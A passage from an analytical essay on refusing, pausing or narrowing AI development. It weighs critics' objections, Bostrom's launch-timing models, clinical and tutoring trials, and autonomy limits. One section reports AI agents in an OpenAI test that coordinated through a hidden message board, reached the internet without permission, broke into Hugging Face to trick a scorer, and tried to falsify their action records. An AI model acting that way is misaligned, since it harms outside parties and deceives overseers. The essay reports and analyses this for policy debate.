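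The probability in such a calculation is also much less reliable than it looks. Researchers can count how often a coin lands heads, but for AGI they have to rely on experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. Loi and colleagues add that easily modelled risks get more attention than slow ones. For instance, human rights abuses might erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against an existential threat.

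This is a strong objection to ranking every policy by its expected effect on the distant future. It is weaker against the case for a pause, because anyone who thinks AI might kill people alive today can support a pause without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also accuse AGI's proponents of treating technology as inevitable. That charge doesn't fairly apply to Grace or the signatories of the 2025 Statement, since they want governments or researchers to prevent its development.

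The suspicion that warnings help the companies is harder to dismiss. Loi and colleagues argue that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing in the near term, because profits continue if AI stays controllable, and nobody will be left to worry about profits if it doesn't. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made a similar point to the BBC in May 2026, calling the companies' warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of AGI's dangers while building such systems himself.

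"Pacing the Frontier" fits this suspicion better than the other texts do. It commits the companies to nothing now, and it tells investors that the companies' researchers may be close to automating AI research. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced a competing AI company, xAI, within months. But the 2025 Statement would prohibit the product that several companies say they are trying to make, so it would make little sense as advertising. A warning can also be true even if it is profitable, so a company's motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence about the danger.

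The critics also do not show how much attention the warnings divert. Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research. The figure shows that safety research is well funded, but the foundation might not otherwise have spent the money on workers' rights.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on computers to carry out tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two reports from the following month let readers compare the dispute over "imaginary" dangers with a real event.

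OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several models could exploit software flaws, which the company ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave one another messages, got onto the internet through OpenAI's systems, and attacked other companies' computers.

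METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In transcripts of their reasoning, agents noted that the attack was outside their assigned task and went ahead anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

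The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because it was meant to bypass a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read very long transcripts. They also let the company remove non-public information, but said the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also says that the agents organised themselves and carried out the break-in.

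One part of the critics' 2023 position no longer holds. They dismissed "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, but these agents found previously unknown security flaws and used them against a real company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

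However, the agents were pursuing a test score, and the intrusion does not show that they were conscious or wanted power. METR describes agents as expressing "great excitement" on finding the message board, which is the sort of language that Bender and Gebru warned about, though the break-in happened however it is described. The attack also fell far short of the loss of civilisation that the 2023 signatories feared, and the July events can't show how likely that loss is.

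The critics' claim about responsibility holds up much better. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the agents took dangerous actions that "no human directed". That is true of the individual steps, but people at OpenAI chose to reduce the safeguards and set tasks that might be impossible. Training had also reinforced complicated forms of cheating. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how serious this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

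If builders answer for their products, OpenAI owes an explanation and probably compensation, whatever its agents were "reasoning". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Lack of intent might settle a criminal complaint without determining who should pay for the damage.

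Pause advocates can accept that companies are responsible for what their AI does and still argue that the AI itself is dangerous, just as the owner of a chemical plant is responsible for an explosion even though the chemicals are dangerous. If a company can't predict what its agents will do, a court can make it pay afterwards, but compensation is little use when the damage is too large to repair. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying after the breach that developers might have to pace AI so society has time to "harden" against its new abilities.

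Neither side's main proposal would clearly have prevented the intrusion. The 2025 prohibition would not have applied, because these models were not superintelligent. "Pacing the Frontier" asks only for tools that governments might use later. Disclosing training data and model architecture would not have revealed a weakness in an internal test. Strict liability for the builder might have made OpenAI investigate the signs in May more seriously. The audited safety protocols in the 2023 letter would have come closest to preventing the intrusion, if the auditors had inspected internal tests as well as finished products.

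### A joint declaration

In March 2026 pause advocates and some of the industry's other critics endorsed a common programme, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The coalition wrote it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). Supporters include the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen. Individual supporters range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a centre for critical research on the industry.

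The declaration repeats the two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. Much of the rest resembles the 2023 reply. The coalition wants developers to be legally liable for defects, companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly, and chatbots not to claim experiences they lack. It also wants people to be able to delete their data from training sets.

Sutherland and colleagues' account of feminist coalitions fits this alliance, because its members can oppose the same companies while wanting different futures. But none of the 33 principles mentions the workers who filter models' outputs, or the environmental damage that Bender described to the BBC. The members' priorities could also conflict if legislators offered a compromise, such as strong liability and labour protections but no limit on superintelligence. An actors' union might reasonably accept, but PauseAI would be giving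 up the demand it cares about most.

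## The objection that refusal abandons people who could benefit

Pause advocates and critical scholars both want to protect people from AI companies, but some of those people already rely on AI. A blind man who uses a chatbot to read his post would lose that help if a campaign got the chatbot withdrawn, and sighted campaigners might not notice. Opponents of refusal argue that refusers can usually manage without the technology, that refusing leaves less careful designers to build harmful systems, and that delay leads to deaths.

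### Refusing from a comfortable position

Laura Portwood-Stacer's *Media Refusal and Conspicuous Non-Consumption* (2013) draws on interviews with people who had given up Facebook or never joined. Some meant their refusal as a protest, but acquaintances could easily take it as a display of superior taste. The title plays on "conspicuous consumption", the economist Thorstein Veblen's term for buying expensive things to show off wealth. Doing without Facebook can also signal status, because it is easiest for people who can find work and keep their friends without it.

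A professor who won't use a chatbot probably writes well already and has colleagues to read her drafts, while a recent immigrant who has to answer a letter from the tax office may have nobody to ask for help. *Position* (2025), a paper that proposes a "right to AI", cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If people have a claim to those benefits, anyone who blocks them owes an explanation. But the paper also calls for communities to have real power over AI, which would presumably include the power to refuse it.

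Privilege explains why some people find refusal easy, but it doesn't show that their reasons are bad. It also matters whether the refusal takes anything from others. Someone who quits Facebook doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The objection is much stronger against a ban, or against designers who decide for their users. The Manifest-No concedes that not everyone can refuse safely, but this doesn't cover people who would rather not refuse at all.

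### Whether to design a better prison

In 2020 the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) recounts the campaign for the ban, led by the architect Raphael Sperry, and the main argument against it. That argument was for harm reduction, which means accepting that a harmful practice will continue for now and making it less harmful. On this view, if America is going to keep locking people up, considerate architects could at least give prisoners daylight and decent ventilation. If they refuse, people who care less about prisoners may do the work.

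Sperry and his colleagues answered that good design is secondary when the people inside should not be there. This argument is convincing for an execution chamber, which no design can make humane, and nearly as convincing for prolonged solitary confinement, which UN officials regard as a form of torture. It is less convincing for ordinary prisons, which the institute's ban did not cover, because a window makes a real difference to someone serving ten years.

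Prospect compares this dispute with Barabas's decision to study judges instead of pursuing harm reduction by building a fairer pretrial risk score. Her team made a tool that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. Barabas has written that refusal "is a beginning that starts with an end", so she meant her refusal to improve the score to be the first step towards imprisoning fewer people.

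But a first step does not help a defendant whose hearing is next week. If courts keep using the old score, a less biased one might get some people released. Prospect gives no evidence that the judge tool freed anyone. Harm reduction therefore has the better case when the harmful system will certainly continue and the improvement is large, and refusal does when the improvement is slight and would help the system survive.

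### Bostrom on the cost of delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today (a "person-affecting" view) and leaves future generations for another paper.

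His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. This is the break-even point, and he does not recommend taking a risk that high. If superintelligence extended remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even point would fall to 33%.

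A second model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. The best time to wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m₀* is today's annual death rate (1/40) and *m₁* is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once.

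Suppose the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, which saves about 2 people in every 100. Meanwhile about 2.5 in 100 die of ordinary causes, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, which comes to 2 in 100. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is only about eight months. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

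| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Small changes to the assumptions can move the best launch date by decades. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again, and adding a moderate aversion to risk makes the best wait 4.4 years. The calculations are useful for showing which assumptions matter, but a government can't rely on them to decide how long to wait.

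Bostrom also models the time before anyone can build the system separately from a pause between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years. This counts against halting training now, but supports refusing to release a finished system until it has been tested further.

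Bostrom also argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This is the privilege objection on the largest scale, in which comfortable people in rich countries prolong a status quo that suits them. But poor people gain only if the treatments reach them. He notes that life expectancy at birth in the richest and poorest countries can differ by more than 25 years, and much of the medicine that would narrow the gap already exists. He leaves open whether the country that leads AI development would keep more of the benefits.

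The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. Whoever launches a superintelligence takes a risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would rather live out their remaining 40 years, whereas a heart patient accepts the risk of an operation only for herself. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish statistician, calls such accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, although he is 58 and Bostrom's reasoning would make him more willing than most to take the risk.

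Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, or faster chips could make progress more abrupt once the pause ended. These are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on what current models do for poorer patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. According to OpenAI, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw after ChatGPT's release that a language model could give these officers a second opinion. Penda then built AI Consult, which reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for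 a serious concern. The officer has to read a red alert but may ignore its advice.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers in each clinic access to the tool, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

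OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The blind rating reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The doctors judged written records, so some of the improvement could be in what officers wrote down rather than in what they did.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured whether patients recovered. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and again assigned officers at random. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not show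 a benefit. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. Experts judged about 4% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

The Gates Foundation funded this trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and one of its senior researchers called the result "reassuring but also sobering". Few patients at such clinics become seriously ill, so detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics have unusually good quality control, so the tool might help more in one with weaker quality control.

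A rare but important benefit may also barely change an average. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a baby with a suspected heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, but the baby's parents would have good reason to resent a campaign that removed the tool.

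Some of the improvement at Penda did not need a language model. Before AI Consult, the clinics used simple decision trees that reminded officers what to do for common conditions. Within a year of introducing them, alongside other efforts to improve care, the clinics raised the share of treatment that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But Korom and colleagues say the decision trees covered too few conditions and left many errors in diagnosis. The answer to Baumer and Silberman's question about low-tech alternatives is therefore mixed in this case.

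### Tutoring in Nigeria and descriptions for blind people

Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a chatbot as a tutor in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025). Secondary school pupils in Nigeria practised English after school for six weeks using Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, with teachers guiding them. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils randomly assigned to a comparison group, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile.

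This is a large gain for six weeks. However, the comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of more time with a teacher. Girls gained most, and so did pupils who were already doing well. The larger gains among stronger pupils count against the expectation that AI will help the weakest pupils first.

In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, added an assistant based on GPT-4 that describes images. A user can photograph a bank letter and have it read aloud without showing it to a stranger.

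Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran two diary studies in which blind and low-vision people used such description apps for two weeks. In the first, published in 2024, 16 people used older image-recognition software and rated their satisfaction with its descriptions at 2.76 out of 5 on average. In the second, published in 2025, the app used a language model that can interpret images, and the average was 4.15. That figure comes from an early analysis of only 60 entries by six people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Participants also trusted the newer app for advice on medicine doses, where a mistake could be dangerous and hard for a blind user to notice.

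### Asking people what they would miss

Designers who consider refusing to build something rarely ask what people would lose without it. Jimin Mun and colleagues asked about this in *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey of 295 people from varied backgrounds. Participants thought of a use for AI, described what might happen if someone developed it and if nobody did, and then decided whether it should be developed. What they expected to happen without it helped predict their decisions. Some also worried about techno-solutionism.

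The survey shows that ordinary people can weigh the downsides of refusal without assuming that technology is always the answer. But the respondents were judging imagined uses, and few of them would have depended on the result. A team considering whether to turn down a project could ask the people it was meant to help the same questions. The Olin students might have learned how much trafficking survivors would have valued the scraper and how much sex workers feared it.

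### When marginalised people refuse

Defenders of refusal can point out that many refusers are not privileged. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is based in Skid Row, one of the poorest parts of Los Angeles. First Nations in Canada took control of their own health survey. SUPERRR, a feminist technology organisation in Berlin, credits women of colour around the world with some of the most important work on the right to refuse harmful technology.

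This disproves the claim that only comfortable people refuse technology. It doesn't show that marginalised people would refuse every technology, because these groups were mostly resisting police surveillance or outside control of their data. All the Penda officers who had AI Consult and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. The officers are not marginalised in the way their poorest patients are, but Korom and colleagues' study and the later trial both give some reason to think the tool was at least safe for those patients.

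Another reply is that companies and charities promise poor people benefits that never arrive. Peru gave laptops to children in rural primary schools under the One Laptop per Child programme, and a randomised study of 318 schools found no improvement in maths or language after about 15 months. The second Penda trial partly fits this pattern, since better notes did not clearly improve patients' health, but the Nigerian trial doesn't. This record is a good reason to demand a trial before spending a lot of money, but not to refuse to run one.

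Disabled scholars have also refused technologies made for them. Liz Jackson, a disabled designer, coined the term "disability dongle" for an elegant device that solves a problem disabled people never had. Gloves that are supposed to translate sign language are a familiar example. They track the hands, but sign languages also use the face and body for grammar. The gloves mainly spare hearing people from learning to sign. The philosopher Ashley Shew calls the belief that technology should fix disabled people "technoableism". In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures* discussion, Alex Taylor questioned the habit of treating access as a set of problems that each need a technical solution.

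These scholars object to designers deciding what disabled people need, not to technology as such. A Deaf person who dislikes the gloves has no reason to object when a blind person likes having letters read aloud. The scholars' objection supports refusing devices that the intended users don't want, but it applies equally to campaigners who would take away a device those users do want.

### What each kind of refusal gives up

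"Refusing AI" can mean withdrawing a tool that people already use, declining to deploy a new one, or not training a more capable model, and each of these gives up something different.

| Decision | What people would lose | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an existing tool | Help they already receive | The second diary study of blind users, and Njeri's account in Michigan Public |
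| Decline to deploy a new tool | Help that current models could give them | The Penda studies by Korom and colleagues and Agweyu and colleagues, the Nigerian trial, and Mun and colleagues' survey |
| Stop training more capable models | Whatever later models would add | Bostrom's calculations, and the rise in satisfaction between the two diary studies |

The Penda and Nigerian trials are weak evidence against halting frontier training, because they used models that already existed and a halt would not stop another clinic or school from adopting them. Korom and colleagues wrote that model quality was no longer the main bottleneck in health AI, and that putting existing models to good use was harder. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly, although slower "reasoning" models could handle difficult medical questions better. A halt could still hurt current users if developers lost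 investors and then raised prices or shut down older models, so governments would need to keep those services running.

An opponent of halting can reply that every existing model was once a future one. If developers had stopped for good before they built language models that interpret images, blind people would still be using the app that scored 2.76. That is a fair reason to count lost improvements against halting. But the size of the last improvement is a poor guide to the size of the next one, and a temporary halt would only delay the benefits, except for people who die before they arrive.

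The number of people refusal would abandon depends mostly on what the next models can do. If they are only somewhat better than today's, a year's delay might mean some missed diagnoses and slower progress at school. Bostrom's much larger numbers depend on a system powerful enough to end ageing, which could also be extremely dangerous. Someone who dismisses superintelligence as hype therefore can't consistently cite his 170,000 deaths a day against a pause. Pause advocates who believe in the danger also have to take those deaths seriously.

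## Do the tests support halting frontier AI, or narrowing it?

Nobody knows exactly what a frontier model can do until after training, so anyone who suspects a training run is a mistake has to judge it beforehand. Baumer and Silberman wrote their three questions for such decisions, though they were thinking of garden sensors and carbon calculators. Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model more capable than any it has now.

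### Three questions about a training run

Testing whether a low-tech approach would work equally well requires a specific task on which to compare the two. A shopper can replace a grocery-list app with pencil, paper and a phone call home, because both produce a shopping list. The planned model will have many uses, such as reading letters, writing software and planning lessons, and good alternatives exist for only some of them. The company could compare the model with its older ones, but only after training it. Baumer and Silberman also suggested "extravention", or removing a technology to see what changes, but that too works only once people are using the technology. The test therefore does not apply to the training run, though it applies to each product later built on the model.

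Nobody has settled whether the model would do more harm than the situation it addresses. Estimates of the chance that AI destroys civilisation run from about 2% to above 90%, and no accident record exists to test them against. Smaller harms are easy to leave out, as Baumer and Silberman noticed with phone apps that encourage people to take the bus. Each app may do some good, but its designers seldom count the mining, energy and toxic waste behind the phones it runs on. A clinic's AI assistant and a school's AI tutor also seem less harmful than they are if nobody counts the harms and risks of the model they share. Uncertainty about the model's net harm would stop the training run only if the developer bore the burden of proof, as Wang and colleagues wanted for software that predicts people's futures.

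The company does worst on the question about substitute problems. Eighteenth-century foresters tried to calculate the most timber they could keep taking from a forest. They left out birds, fungi and rotting wood, and ended up with poor soil and diseased trees. AI developers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in real use, partly because test material leaks into training data and developers fit their models to the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an extreme case, because they were trying to trick an automated scorer.

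Under these tests, a company should not build a new model if its only evidence of need is a benchmark. If it can show that current models handle some group's problem badly, as older image-recognition software did for blind users, the question is open again.

### A system with no stated purpose

The three answers give halting only modest support. Some critics, however, would treat the failure of the low-tech test as a reason not to build. They argue that a system can't be tested if nobody can say what it is for, and that nobody should build a system that can't be tested.

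Gebru and Torres made this argument in their 2024 paper on AGI. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by standard methods but cannot properly test "undefined" systems like AGI for safety. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that they think the race to build systems for any task has already produced products that are unsafe because they have no defined scope.

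The argument is sound as far as failure rates go, because a failure rate depends on the conditions of use. Suppose a model gets 1% of homework questions wrong and 10% of questions about drug doses. If a tester's sample is 90% homework and 10% dose questions, the overall error rate is 1.9%. In a clinic where those proportions are reversed, the same model is wrong 9.1% of the time. The maker of a tumour detector can find out what mix of scans a hospital sees and sample from it. A frontier developer doesn't know what mix of questions its model will get, so it has no single error rate to measure.

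Engineers can test a general-purpose computer processor without knowing which programs people will run, because every instruction has an exact specification. Nobody has written a comparable specification for what counts as a good answer to every question people might ask an AI model.

On a podcast in December 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director of DAIR, complained that proponents of a newer attempt to define AGI were hiding this flaw rather than fixing it. They had a point, since a definition would let researchers recognize when they had reached AGI but wouldn't specify what anyone would use it for.

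A clear purpose doesn't guarantee a well-behaved system, though. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under realistic conditions training always produces a model that departs from its intended objective, however well the developer specified it. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, it learns from limited data, and training may stop short of the best version it could reach. The paper calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the training method, so it should apply to the tumour detector as well. The detector's advantage over a general-purpose system is that testers know where to look for its mistakes.

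Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call reliance on a tool's flexibility "generality debt", after the "technical debt" programmers build up by taking shortcuts. A developer who counts on a model being useful for something puts off deciding what it is for, which makes the decision more work later. AGI is an especially vague target, and neither of the definitions OpenAI has used identifies a problem that someone needs solved. Its public definition was a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while its agreement with Microsoft reportedly required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

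They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and share computing power among them more evenly. They concede that a better definition of AGI might solve the problem, but argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. This is a good case for changing what researchers aim at but a weaker one for stopping a training run, because a company could drop the word "AGI" and train exactly the same model.

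Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, come closer to a rule for particular systems. They want developers to work out with the people a system affects what it is for, whom it serves and who will run it. If dissent persists among those people, developers should keep open the option of not designing the system. A frontier developer can say who will run its model but not what it is for. But Dobbe and colleagues don't say how much dissent should end a project, and some people object to almost every important technology.

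### Where to draw the line on autonomy

Two of the AGI paper's contributors, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, also worked on a proposal that limits autonomy and leaves generality alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of control:

- The program displays what the model writes and does nothing else with it.
- The model's output decides which of several paths the program takes.
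- The model chooses which of the available tools to run, and with what inputs.
- The model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
- The model writes new code and runs it.

At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can limit what it does, such as by blocking it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

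They used research and companies' marketing to compile benefits and risks under 14 headings, such as accuracy and truthfulness. They compared these by reasoning rather than by counting accidents. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but they accept that benefits can grow with autonomy under several headings, including efficiency. They are therefore better read as arguing that the extra benefits don't justify the extra danger.

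The boundary is also less clear than the five levels suggest. Coding assistants that write and run programs are now common, and the levels place them at the top. But Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an assistant that stays inside a sealed test environment. OpenAI thought it had sealed off the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to show that its constraints hold.

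Mitchell and colleagues don't ask anyone to stop training more capable models. They would even accept AGI if people always kept some control over it.

### Tool AI and Scientist AI

People who fear losing control of AI have proposed similar limits. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems must not be built until someone can guarantee that they are secure. He would permit "Tool AI", which people use and control, and claims that it can provide almost everything humanity wants from AI. Nobody can check that prediction without knowing what AGI would have provided.

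In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing agency from AI while keeping its intelligence. Their "Scientist AI" would not pursue goals of its own in the world. They would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or restrict it to hypothetical questions. Such training never rewards the model for what happens after it answers, so it should be less likely to produce a system that steers events. They present these measures as ways to reduce the risk of agency emerging, not to rule it out.

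The table applies each proposal's criterion to three systems, including some that its proponents did not discuss.

| Proposal | Detector for one kind of tumour | Highly capable general model that only answers questions | Highly capable general agent beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| *Keep The Future Human* | Accept | Accept within a limit on computation | Reject until it is secure |
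| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | Accept | Accept if it has no agency | Reject until researchers can control it |

All four proposals have the same implications for the first and last systems, but they differ on the general model that only answers questions. Scientist AI would be such a model, and Gebru and Torres's argument counts against it because its uses would be open-ended.

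They also differ over how long a refusal should last. Aguirre would allow development beyond his limits after strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue. Bengio and colleagues say one of Scientist AI's main uses would be to help build superintelligent AI more safely. For them, narrowing could be a step toward the kind of system that Gebru and Torres want researchers to stop pursuing.

A rule against general systems would also not cover many of the tradition's original targets. COMPAS, PredPol and police facial recognition each have a narrow purpose and little autonomy, so all four proposals could allow them. Wang and colleagues, Stark and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition rejected these systems for what they do to people. Anyone who shares those objections needs a list of forbidden purposes as well as a rule against general systems.

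### Three objections to allowing only narrow AI

Much of AI's value may come from its generality. A blind man who photographs a bank letter today may need to read an oven dial tomorrow, and he can't install a separate app for every object. At Penda's clinics, GPT-4o helped officers with cases that the older decision trees didn't cover.

Defenders of narrowing can reply that Penda gave GPT-4o one job, checking officers' notes, and tested it on that job. The product, AI Consult, had a bounded use even though the underlying model did not. This is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from training models to selling them. Gebru and Torres's point about testing then supports a rule that companies may sell a general model only for uses they have tested, and that rule would not stop anyone from training one.

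Under such a rule, the developer that sells the model should pay for the tests, because few clinics could find sponsors for trials as large as Penda's.

Another objection is that a narrow system can be very dangerous. A program that designs toxins has a clear purpose, and the better it performs in tests, the more harm it could do. The same goes for software that only finds flaws in other software. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, argued that automating AI research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly produces better AI, and that this path doesn't rely on AGI agents.

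When a system has a known purpose, regulators at least know what to control. They can restrict who uses the toxin program and require laboratories to screen orders for dangerous materials. This approach is reasonable for biology but less reassuring for automated AI research, where narrow tools that are harmless individually might be dangerous in combination. Being able to test a system is useful for safety, but testing may show that nobody should have the system.

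The last objection is that officials could not enforce the line between narrow and general AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model performs, the variety of data it handles and whether it works on data unlike its training data. A model trained only on medical records that answers any question a doctor types would be narrow in the data it handles but general in the tasks it performs.

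Limits on autonomy are no easier to enforce, because the five levels describe the program built around a model. A customer can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by adding a few lines of code that run its answers as commands, even if the developer never sold an agent.

Aguirre's main answer is to limit computation, which officials can measure. The limit would need regular adjustment as training methods improve. If training a forbidden system takes 100 units, the limit is 50, and better methods halve the requirement each year, a developer could train the system legally after one year. *Keep The Future Human* proposes in its appendices that an agency be able to lower the limit as methods improve, or raise it if developers can guarantee safety. It also proposes strict, joint and several liability for highly general, capable and autonomous systems. A victim would not have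 to prove negligence and could recover full damages from any one responsible company.

These replies are workable, but a limit on computation does not enforce narrowness. It would halt the biggest training runs whatever their purpose, so it would stop a very large weather-forecasting model and allow a small general chatbot. Rules about purpose are easier to apply when a company sells a product, because a regulator can compare the advertised uses with the tests. Halting the biggest runs and keeping AI narrow therefore requires two rules, one for training and one for sales, and the tests in this tradition mainly support the rule for sales.

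### Whether audits shrink frontier AI or license it

Governments could instead let developers train general models but require outsiders to examine them. One way to judge that compromise is to adapt the four questions in Critical Resistance's test for police reforms: does the measure reduce developers' funding, challenge the belief that more capable models will make people safer, take away some of the developers' tools, or reduce the scale of their training?

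A safety evaluation that produces only a published score fails the tests of money, tools and scale, and probably the test of belief. Like police with an audited PredPol, the developer goes ahead as planned and now has evidence that outsiders have examined the model. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres make the related argument that treating AGI as a safety problem lets companies pose as protectors of humanity while they release unsafe products and avoid accountability.

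METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It took no money or chips away from OpenAI, but it may have passed the test on belief, because its findings make it harder to believe that developers have their systems under control.

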